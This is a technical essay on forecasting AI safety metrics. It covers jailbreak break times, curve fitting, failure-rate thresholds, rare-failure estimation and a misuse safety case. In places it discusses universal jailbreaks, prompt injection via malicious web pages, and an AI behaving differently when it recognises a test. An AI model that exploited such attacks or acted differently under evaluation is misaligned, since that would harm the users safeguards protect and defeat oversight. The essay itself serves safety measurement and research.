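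In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers also use automation to find jailbreaks. OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a standard AI chip.

Once computers do most of the searching, expert hours no longer measure the effort. At invented prices of \$200 an hour for an expert and \$2 for a chip, 7 hours of expert work would cost as much as 700 hours on a chip. A team that switched from experts to chips would report a break time near zero at the same total cost. The cost in money would be easier to extrapolate, though it would still fall whenever the tools improved or computing got cheaper. Davies called break time a rough metric and said that AISI was working on better ones.

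Adaptive tests may also make systems look weaker than they are in use. Anthropic points out that the attackers in its tests can practise on the exact scenarios, whereas real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its AI system, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This objection is fair for attacks on one well-monitored target but weaker for prompt injection, because many AI agents can read the same malicious web page, so an attacker can make many attempts without returning to the same target.

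### Cost to attackers

A longer break time means the first person to find a universal jailbreak has to work harder. That may deter people with little time or skill, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. But once an attacker shares a method, others can use it without having to discover it themselves. In AISI's 10-minute break, for example, the expert used a method that was already public.

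A model's protection against jailbreaks depends partly on how fast its developer finds and blocks them. Suppose an attacker discovers a jailbreak after 7 hours of work, and it then circulates for 30 days before the developer fixes it. Doubling the discovery time would not shorten those 30 days, but a fix within a day would leave later attackers far less time to use the jailbreak. If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer can't fix the copies already in circulation.

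AISI argues that delay is valuable even if safeguards eventually fail, because governments and companies can use the time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. It also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since its answer may be wrong or useless to a novice. To estimate how much risk a given break time removes, one must make assumptions about who the attackers are and what they can do with the answers.

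No value for the time it takes to jailbreak a model represents an unbreakable system, since a model that takes 700 hours to break has still been broken, as has one that takes 7. A forecaster can extend the curve to estimate when a jailbreak will take a working year to find, but not when people will stop finding them altogether.

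## Choosing a curve for a short series with a ceiling

Some measures of safety techniques, such as the time it takes to find a jailbreak, can grow without limit. But most are scores between 0 and 1, and a straight line fitted to rising scores eventually passes 1. Suppose a technique scores 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.62 and 0.70 in years 0 to 4, and success means 0.95. The regression line starts at 0.22 and rises by 0.127 a year, so it reaches 0.95 at about year 5.7 and passes 1 about five months later. The yearly gains have already begun to shrink, from 0.15 in each of the first two years to 0.12 and then 0.08. A forecaster therefore needs a curve that levels off, and must choose the score at which it does.

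### Three curves that level off

The logistic curve is a symmetrical S:

$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ sets the speed, and $t_0$ is the date of fastest growth, when the score is half the ceiling. The Gompertz curve is a lopsided S:

$$y(t) = K\exp\!\big(-e^{-r(t - t_0)}\big)$$

The Gompertz curve grows fastest at $K/e$, about 37% of the ceiling, and then takes longer to climb the rest of the way. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, describes the logistic and Gompertz curves as the most widely used S-curves in its field.

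The saturating power law is the autoencoder law turned upside down, with a ceiling in place of the floor:

$$y(x) = K - A\,x^{-\alpha}$$

This curve has no S-shape on ordinary axes because its gains shrink from the start. The variable $x$ is usually a resource such as compute. If the resource doubles every year, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks by the same percentage each year.

For a metric that should fall, such as attack success rate, a forecaster can fit the same curves to one minus the score.

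If the ceiling is known, fitting a logistic takes no more than ordinary regression. Rearranging its formula gives

$$\ln\frac{y}{K - y} = r(t - t_0)$$

The left side is the logit of the score (the log odds when $K = 1$), and it rises in a straight line if the curve is logistic. The logit stretches the scale near the ceiling. With $K = 1$, going from 0.50 to 0.70 adds 0.85 to the logit, while going from 0.70 to 0.95 adds 2.10. A Gompertz curve becomes a straight line under the transform $-\ln(-\ln(y/K))$. For a power law, $\ln(K - y)$ falls in a straight line against $\ln x$.

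### Five readings, many dates

With a ceiling of 1, the five invented readings have these logits:

| Year | Score | Logit | Gain in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −1.39 | |
| 1 | 0.35 | −0.62 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.36 |

The regression line through the logits is $-1.249 + 0.558\,t$. The threshold of 0.95 has a logit of 2.944, so the crossing comes at

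$$t^* = \frac{2.944 + 1.249}{0.558} \approx 7.5$$

The last column gives reason to doubt this date. If the score followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the yearly gains in logit would be roughly equal, but they shrink every year. With a ceiling of 0.80, the gains are 0.85, 0.76, 0.73 and 0.71, which are much closer to equal.

The next table repeats the calculation for other curves and ceilings. The typical miss is the root mean square difference between the curve and the five scores.

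| Curve | Ceiling | Typical miss | Year it reaches 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | None | 0.021 | 5.7 |
| Logistic | 1 | 0.024 | 7.5 |
| Gompertz | 1 | 0.012 | 9.0 |
| Power law, resource doubling yearly | 1 | 0.010 | 11.2 |
| Gompertz | 0.96 | 0.009 | 12.3 |
| Gompertz | 0.90 | 0.005 | Never |
| Logistic | 0.80 | 0.006 | Never |

The straight line, which is certainly wrong in the long run, fits slightly better than the logistic with a ceiling of 1. The two curves that fit best never reach the threshold. Lowering the Gompertz ceiling from 1 to 0.96 delays the crossing by more than three years, even though the two Gompertz curves differ by less than 0.004 at every reading.

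If the forecaster treats the ceiling as a third unknown, its estimated value depends mostly on which formula they picked. The best-fitting logistic has a ceiling of about 0.77 and the best-fitting Gompertz has one of about 0.85, while the power law fits best with a ceiling of 1, the highest allowed.

Measurement error widens the range further. If each score comes from a test with 200 questions, chance gives it a standard error of about 0.033. The standard error of the logistic's ceiling is about 2.6 times as large, or 0.09, and every curve in the table is compatible with the readings. With 1,000 questions per test, the logistic with a ceiling of 1 misses the readings by more than chance would explain, but the Gompertz and power-law curves with that ceiling still fit well, as do the curves that never reach 0.95. More questions would therefore rule out some curves, but the forecaster still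 wouldn't know whether the score will ever reach 0.95.

### What happened to earlier S-curve forecasts

Early readings contain little information about the ceiling for a simple mathematical reason. While $y$ is far below $K$, the logistic is almost exactly exponential:

$$y(t) \approx K e^{-r t_0}\, e^{rt}$$

The ceiling $K$ and the midpoint $t_0$ affect the early curve almost entirely through the product $K e^{-r t_0}$. A forecaster could double the ceiling, move the midpoint later by $\ln 2 / r$ years and get nearly the same early curve.

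*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) concluded that S-curves often fit past data very well but tend to predict poorly unless the data cover both sides of the point of fastest growth. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found the same problem in data simulated from a logistic curve, where early and middle readings alone gave relatively poor estimates of the growth rate and ceiling.

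The best-known attempt to quantify this is more encouraging. Modis (1994), working with Alain Debecker, fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. They found that if the data cover at least half of the curve's height and each reading is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling is below 20% with 90% confidence. Modis (2007) restated this rule in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* but gave the confidence as 95%, so a forecaster who uses the rule should check the original tables.

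In the invented series, an error of 20% means the logistic ceiling, estimated at 0.77, could be anywhere between 0.62 and 0.92. The last reading rules out the lower part of that range, and the upper end is still below the threshold. But the rule assumes that the curve is logistic. It is also somewhat circular, because a forecaster needs an estimate of the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half the curve.

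Ceilings become predictable late in the process. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fitted a logistic to cumulative US crude oil production by traditional methods. The data covered 85% of the fitted curve, and the look-up tables put the ceiling's uncertainty at 2.8% with 95% confidence. Few safety techniques have monthly measurements, let alone decades of them.

Even a long series can end too early to fit an S-curve reliably. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted the Bass model, an S-curve for the spread of new products, to 33 quarters of data. Its forecasts for the next five quarters were off by 47% on average, compared with 16% for the study's best model, which represents individual households' decisions. The study attributes the Bass model's poor forecasts to the early stage of adoption, before the data had formed an S.

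Fitted curves also tend to put the ceiling too low. According to Modis, the fitted curve flattens as early as the procedure allows, and noisier readings make this worse. He tries several weightings of the data and keeps the one with the highest reasonable ceiling, but his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low after ten years. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, also recommends favouring the highest ceiling.

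The curves with low ceilings fitted the invented series best, but some of that advantage may come from the bias, so the forecaster shouldn't conclude from the fit alone that success is impossible. Always choosing the highest ceiling would be a poor remedy, though, because it would make the predicted success date earlier or produce a date where a lower ceiling gives none.

### Backtests on AI benchmarks

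In a backtest, the forecaster fits a method to older data and checks its predictions against later results. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups. They then fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The errors count only models that set a new record:

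| What the method uses to predict a score | Typical error from release date | Typical error from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The input alone | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| The input, by way of a rating from users' votes | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| The input, by way of a common factor in benchmark scores | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Fitting an S-curve directly to release dates is the closest of these to the usual forecast for a safety metric. Its typical error of 0.125 is more than twice the distance between a threshold of 0.95 and a perfect score. If the invented score is 0.125 below the logistic forecast when the crossing is due, and then follows the same curve with a delay, it will cross the threshold 2.5 years late. Because Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 1 for all six benchmarks, their backtest doesn't show how well anyone can estimate a ceiling.

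Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, let the ceiling vary. They used thousands of publicly available models to estimate, for each amount of training compute, the score that 98% of models stay below. They fitted this boundary to the models of one period and checked it against those of the next, typically three months later. The share of models below the boundary differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points for the S-curve, compared with 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute. That is a good result, but less precise than it looks, because only 2% of models should be above the boundary and an error of 2.2 points could mean that about twice as many were.

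The boundary was stable on four of the six benchmarks. In mathematics it kept moving up, so a ceiling estimated from one period was too low for the next. Zhang and colleagues tested only amounts of compute that the earlier models had also covered, so the estimate failed even without extrapolating to new amounts of compute. Such a ceiling reflects the methods in use at the time, and better methods can raise it. For example, AI agents raised the performance gap recovered on chat preferences from 0.23 to 0.97.

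Backtests are less helpful for choosing between curves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared an S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1, a shape taken from earlier work by Owen, and the two predicted held-out scores about equally well. This is unsurprising, since the curves are nearly the same in the middle of the range. They differ more near the ceiling, which is also where a demanding threshold lies.

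A more flexible formula can extrapolate better if there are enough data. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) extended the saturating power law with "breaks", points where the curve bends from one power law to another. On a benchmark of scaling results, this broken law extrapolated better than all four simpler formulas tested on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. The ordinary saturating power law was best on 4% and 5%. On one ImageNet test, the broken law had a log error of 0.006, compared with 0.046 for the saturating power law.

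This formula has too many unknown constants to fit the invented series. The saturating power law has three, and each break adds three more, so a curve with one break has six, but the series has only five readings.

Even perfectly precise measurements wouldn't reveal a sharp break in advance. When Caballero and colleagues trained models to add four-digit numbers, performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only with results from training on at least 720 examples. In a noise-free simulation, they still needed results from at least 415. A safety technique's progress could have a similar break, in either direction, and five smooth readings from before the break would give no sign of it.

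### Problems in the data

A published series may contain only records, meaning results that beat every earlier one. Pimpale and colleagues select their data this way because they want to predict the best model available. But if the invented score stays at about 0.70 in years 5 and 6, both readings might fail to set a record. The chart would then end with the rise to 0.70 in year 4 and leave out the best evidence of a ceiling.

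Records also rise by luck. If a technique has stopped improving at 0.70 and each test has a standard error of 0.03, the best of five results will average about 0.735. Plotting every result and marking the records avoids both problems.

Noise near the ceiling causes trouble when the forecaster works with logits. For a test with $n$ questions and a true score of $p$, the standard errors are

$$\text{SE}(y) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}(\text{logit}) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

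With 200 questions, the error in the logit is 0.14 at a score of 0.50 and 0.32 at 0.95. Ordinary regression gives both readings the same weight, so the noisier one has too much influence. If the technique gets all 200 questions right, the logit is infinite and regression fails. Fitting the curve to the numbers of right and wrong answers solves both problems, but a score of 0.95 on 200 questions is still compatible with a true score anywhere from about 0.91 to 0.97.

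The spacing of the readings matters as much as their number. Suppose a team published one result in year 0 and four more between years 3.5 and 4. A straight line fitted to them will pass almost exactly through the first result, whatever it is, and the other four will mainly fix the line's height at the other end. The five readings therefore give little more information about the trend than two would, and they can't show whether progress slowed between year 0 and year 3.5.

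Several papers from one group also contain less information than the same number from different groups. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) reports that 73% of a collection of 71 public measurements of AI progress came from a single programme, METR's time horizons. By a standard index of concentration, the collection was equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. The collection is not exhaustive, but the problem is probably worse for safety techniques, since often only the group that invented a technique measures it. A constant error in that group's test also does more harm when fitting a bounded curve than a straight line, because estimating the ceiling requires scores at the right level.

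The newest reading strongly affects the estimated ceiling. In the invented series, raising the last reading from 0.70 to 0.73 moves the ceiling of the best-fitting logistic curve from about 0.77 to about 0.84. The newest reading is also often the least reliable. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that developers themselves publish most benchmark scores for leading models, and that independent checks follow weeks to months later.

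The way people run a test can change the score by far more than 0.03. Pimpale and colleagues measured a score of about 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, using a deliberately simple set of tools. The best public system built on the same model scored 62.2%. Their forecasts for January 2026 differed by a similar amount, at 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best ones.

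When a new version of a test replaces the old one, a forecaster needs systems tested on both versions to join the two series. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and its successor MMLU-Pro. In logits, a gain on the old test corresponded to a nearly equal gain on the new one, with a slope of 0.98. In raw scores, the slope was 1.31. A forecaster could therefore join these series by adding a constant to the logits, but adding a constant to the raw scores would distort the trend. Six models are too few to be sure that the slope in logits is close to 1, since Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 23.

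### Reporting the chance that the score never gets there

A forecaster can use outside evidence about the ceiling by setting a prior, which assigns probabilities to different ceilings before fitting the curve. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) does something similar for AI agents working on long tasks. It predicts their scores after 6 to 12 hours from their scores at 2 and 4 hours. Two scores are too few to determine a ceiling, so it uses the typical ratio of ceiling to four-hour score from other tasks in the same category. For a safety test, the evidence could be the final scores on similar tests or the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. If the key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a technique that is always right will score 0.95.

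Holding out the latest readings gives a partial check on the curve's shape. When fitted only to years 0 to 2, the straight line and the logistic with a ceiling of 1 both predict 0.80 for year 4, when the actual score was 0.70. The Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 1 predicts 0.74. The logistic with a ceiling of 0.80, the Gompertz with a ceiling of 0.90, and the power law with a ceiling of 1 each miss by only about 0.015. The check rules out the earliest forecast dates, but the three best curves still disagree, since one crosses the threshold in year 11.2 and two never do. The check is also biased toward the lower ceilings, because they were chosen after all five readings had been seen.

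With a longer history, a forecaster can repeat the check from many starting dates. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested forecasts of technology costs this way, usually fitting each forecast to five yearly growth rates. The errors for any one technology aren't independent, so 20 tests on a single series provide less evidence than 20 independent tests.

When several curves remain plausible, averaging their forecasts is safer than choosing one. *Technological Forecasting* listed 29 growth models and tried them on simulated data. It found a class of plausible models easier to identify than the best one, and then combined their forecasts. For extrapolations of AI performance, *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most existing methods still give a single estimate.

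One simple way to average is to give curve $i$ the weight

$$w_i \propto p_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{S_i}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is its prior probability, $S_i$ is the sum of its squared misses, and $\sigma$ is the standard error of a reading. Take five curves from the earlier table: the logistic, Gompertz and power law with a ceiling of 1, the Gompertz with 0.90 and the logistic with 0.80. Once the ceiling is fixed, each has two unknown constants, so none has an unfair advantage from flexibility. The probability of never reaching 0.95 is the combined weight of the two curves with low ceilings:

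| Prior probability of never crossing | After the five readings, 200 questions each | After the five readings, 1,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 31% |
| 40% | 51% | 73% |
| 70% | 78% | 90% |

With 200 questions per test, the readings barely move the forecast away from the prior. With 1,000 they move it further, but the forecast still ranges from 31% to 90% depending on the prior. Anyone publishing a forecast should therefore state the prior and, because of the bias towards low ceilings, show how the forecast changes with a more optimistic one.

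If the five curves start with equal probabilities and each test has 200 questions, the forecast is a 27% chance of crossing by year 10, a 49% chance by year 12 and a 51% chance of never crossing. This forecast has no median date because the chance of never crossing is above 50%. A forecaster who left out the two curves that never cross would report a median of year 9.0 from the same readings.

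## What metric value would be enough

The example in the last section set a threshold of 0.95 for an invented score without showing that reaching it would keep people safe. To justify a threshold, a forecaster has to start with how much harm people will tolerate and calculate the failure rate that would cause that much harm. For a widely used AI system, that rate can be as low as one failure in 100 million requests. For some safety metrics, nobody yet knows how to do this calculation.

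### From tolerated harm to a failure rate

The expected harm per year is a product of four terms:

$$H = N \times p \times q \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of opportunities for failure in a year, and $p$ is the probability that the safeguard under study fails at one of them. The probability that every other safeguard then misses the failure too is $q$, and $h$ is the average harm when it gets through. If people will tolerate harm of at most $H_{\max}$, the highest acceptable failure rate is

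$$p_{\max} = \frac{H_{\max}}{N\,q\,h}$$

Suppose a system with no other safeguards ($q = 1$) answers a billion requests a year, and its developer tolerates ten failures a year. The failure rate can then be at most $10/10^9 = 10^{-8}$.

The same system needs different thresholds for different kinds of failure, as these invented figures for a chatbot with no other safeguards show:

| Failure | Opportunities a year | Tolerated failures a year | Highest failure rate |
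|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting a user | 1 billion | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Revealing another user's data | 1 billion | 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| Helping with fraud | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Helping with a weapon of mass destruction | 100 | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 |

The threshold for weapons requests is looser here than the one for data leaks only because so few people ask about weapons. If the person behind each of the 100 requests were willing to try 1,000 times, the threshold would fall to 1 in 100 million.

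The threshold also gets stricter as systems become more capable. A more capable system's answers do more damage when misused, which raises $h$. People also give it more work, which raises $N$, and they may find its mistakes harder to spot, which raises $q$. A forecaster who holds the threshold fixed will therefore get a date that is too early. Suppose the failure rate starts at $10^{-4}$ and halves every year, and the threshold is $10^{-8}$. The failure rate reaches the threshold in 13.3 years. If the number of requests doubles every two years, the threshold halves every two years and the wait doubles to 26.6 years. If the number of requests doubles every year, the failure rate never reaches the threshold.

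Civil aviation has used explicit numerical safety requirements for decades. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per flying hour. At that rate, the probability of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1, which implies that the fleet flies roughly 100 million hours in total.

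AI developers rarely give the corresponding number. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly define acceptable risk by capability thresholds (levels of performance that trigger extra precautions) rather than by the likelihood and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's definition of severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition helps fix $h$, but the developer doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept, so $H_{\max}$ is unknown.

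### Testing for one failure in 100 million

If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons who haven't yet seen a complication. If no complication occurs in n operations, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n. By the same rule, 129 browser scenarios without a successful attack are compatible with a true attack success rate of 2.3%.

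To show that a failure rate is below $10^{-8}$, a developer needs about 300 million trials with no failures. A single failure raises the requirement to about 470 million trials.

| Score | Failures per billion requests | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 million | 300 |
| 99.9% | 1 million | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 99.999999% | 10 | 300 million |

On a chart that runs from 0 to 100%, a rise from 99% to 99.9% is barely visible, yet it cuts failures tenfold. The whole distance from 99% to the last row is less than one point. A straight line rising 5 points a year would cover that distance in under three months, but if failures halve every year, it takes 20 years. For thresholds this strict, a forecaster should plot the failure rate on a logarithmic axis.

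At an invented price of one cent per response, 300 million trials would cost \$3 million, which may be manageable. Judging the responses is harder. A grading program that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag 30,000 of them, and people would have to search these for the real failures. If the system were exactly at the threshold, there would be three real failures on average. If the program overlooks half of all real failures, the developer needs twice as many trials.

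The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. A million rewordings of the same request provide much less evidence than a million requests from different people.

### What Littlewood and Strigini showed

Littlewood and Strigini worked out what a clean test implies about software that runs continuously. If it has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, and the observer had no useful prior knowledge of its failure rate, the probability that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

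$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the software has a 99% chance of running without failure for the next 10 hours but only a 50% chance for the next 1,000. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure must first watch the software run for a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years on a single machine.

Finding and fixing faults helps less and less over time, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. That 3.6-fold improvement required almost twelve times as much total testing time. If the relationship continued, a further thousandfold improvement would take roughly 500,000 times as much testing. Littlewood and Strigini also cite a study of large systems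 in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. A fix can also introduce new faults, so the developer has to build up a new record of clean operation after each fix, and likewise after each new version of an AI model.

Strong prior evidence could in principle replace some of the testing, but a good record of past projects adds little. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its past projects, and the observer started with no opinion about its success rate, the probability that the next project succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes this is 92%, which is far from near-certainty that the next system meets a very strict requirement.

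Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the lowest failure probability anyone can validate for software depends on the system and on how much evidence people can gather. They reject the fixed limit, such as $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$, that later readers often attributed to the 1993 paper. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible by then, so they put more weight on other doubts, such as whether the program that checks the results is reliable. Language models are in a similar position, since running many copies at once is easy but verifying what they produce is hard.

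### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Developers can use past conversations to test a new model realistically before release. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, generates a new one with the new model, and counts the failures. After the release, it repeats the count on real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that for GPT-5.4, among kinds of failure whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts had the correct direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from difficult prompts.

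This method also has too little data when failures are very rare. The study used about 1.3 million conversations across four models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Even if all of them had tested one model and none had shown a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about $2.3 \times 10^{-6}$, 230 times the threshold in the example.

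Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to use small tests to predict how models would behave in much larger deployments. A query that doesn't produce a harmful answer on one try may still produce one occasionally. They therefore used each query's elicitation probability, the share of its responses that show the unwanted behaviour, which provides information about risk even if no harmful answer has appeared.

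Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of every query in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them against $\ln n$, where a score that only one query in $n$ exceeds is plotted at $\ln n$.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment and convert the score back to a probability.

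The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution.

On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\log_{10} p$ by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. Then $-\log_{10} p$ falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. It falls to 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000, which gives a forecast of about 1.7% for the worst query in 100,000. A small error in the data can change the forecast substantially. If the second probability were $2 \times 10^{-4}$, the forecast would be 3.9%.

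Jones and colleagues tested this by requesting instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For the worst query, across a range of test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten. The average error in that test was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so some of the rest must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

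Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole responses and looked for a keyword. They correctly predicted three quarters of the time whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The deployments in these tests were at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluation. To forecast a billion requests at that ratio, a developer would need an evaluation of about a million queries. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones and that attackers don't adapt to the model.

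The method can underpredict failures when the tail has a different shape. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), a later study, used the method to forecast how likely language models were to begin a response to real toxic prompts with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. Underprediction can be severe if deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. The paper proposes training models so that their failures are easier to forecast, which cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two small experiments.

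For a single known query, developers can estimate rare failures without extrapolating. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful answers more often, samples from it, and corrects for the difference:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} B(o_i)\,\frac{P(o_i)}{Q(o_i)}$$

Here $B(o_i)$ is 1 if answer $o_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, while $P$ and $Q$ are that answer's probabilities under the original and unsafe models. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and each of those is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe model, the estimate is $10^{-4}$. At that rate, 500 answers sampled from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones. To use this method, the developer still has to know which queries to check.

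### From red-team hours to risk

Failure rates are a poor measure when attackers keep trying until they succeed. For such attackers, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) converts the effort of getting past safeguards into expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This one covers a hypothetical developer's AI assistant that could help novices (people with little expertise and less than \$30,000) cause large-scale harm.

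Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, people whose job is to get past the safeguards, then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. Each member's results give a curve of how many requests the assistant had fulfilled after a given time. The developer adds time for account bans, which a separate team measures, and extends the curves. The result is $E(r)$, the total time needed to get past the safeguards for $r$ requests.

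Next comes what Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model. In any scenario, the annual risk is

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage from a successful one, $f(t)$ describes how much time people invest, and $p(t)$ is their chance of success after investing time $t$. Safeguards change $p(t)$ by making the same progress take longer. If a novice with an unguarded assistant makes $Q$ requests per unit of time, then

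$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. The developer releases the assistant only if the uplift is below a threshold.

In the following invented example, every day of useful work requires two more days of getting past safeguards, so everything takes three times as long:

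| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.05% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 9 months | 10% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| Average | | 0.065% | 0.76% | 0.13% |

With 20 attempts a year and damage of \$10 billion per success, the unguarded assistant adds \$1.39 billion of expected harm a year, and the guarded one adds \$130 million. If people will tolerate at most \$130 million, safeguards must triple the time an attempt takes. A forecaster could then ask when safeguards will reach that threshold.

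The red team's results are the best-measured part of this calculation. The weakest inputs are the number of attempts, the time people will invest, their chance of success and the damage they would do, which come largely from expert judgement. Large attacks by novices are so rare that there is little evidence to check those judgements against. If the share of attempts lasting nine months rises from 10% to 20%, with fewer one-month attempts to compensate, the damage added by the guarded assistant rises from \$130 million to \$230 million. A tenfold error in the damage estimate changes the result tenfold. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that such a model is generally better than none.

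The risk model also assumes that attempts are independent, that their number is fixed, and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. The wider safety case has to show that the AI behaves the same in testing as in use, which is harder if it can recognise a test.

A universal jailbreak could undo much of the protection once it is public. The developer in the safety case therefore keeps testing after release and promises to fix problems within a month. In a simulation with example settings, risk took three months to exceed the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for harm that a user can cause within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases open.

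### Which metrics can have a threshold today

Only jailbreak resistance has a published method for estimating harm from the metric, and that method works only for a specified kind of misuse. It requires knowing how long a persistent attacker would need to find an attack that works, which an attack success rate on a fixed list doesn't measure.

For PGR, a forecaster can derive a threshold if the task has known answers and someone can say how many errors are acceptable. With teacher, student and ceiling accuracies of $w$, $s$ and $c$, the student's error rate is

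$$1 - s = (1 - c) + (1 - \text{PGR})(c - w)$$

If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a maximum acceptable error rate of 22% requires a PGR of at least 0.9. A maximum of 10% can't be met, because even a PGR of 1 leaves 20% of the answers wrong. Even with known answers, it is unclear how often an error in supervision would lead to harmful behaviour later, so the expected harm still can't be calculated.

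No one can yet derive a threshold for the explained share. The equation uses the probability that researchers overlook a dangerous mechanism, and an average over ordinary text doesn't reveal it. A test in which some models contain known problems and researchers try to find them would give a better estimate.

Reconstruction error is less directly related to harm, because a low error doesn't guarantee that people can interpret the dictionary. Researchers at Google DeepMind have asked how low the error needs to be, but nobody has derived an answer from how much harm would be tolerable. A forecast of when the error will reach 0.05 may be correct, but that date has no known connection to safety.

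| Metric | Can a forecaster derive a threshold? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
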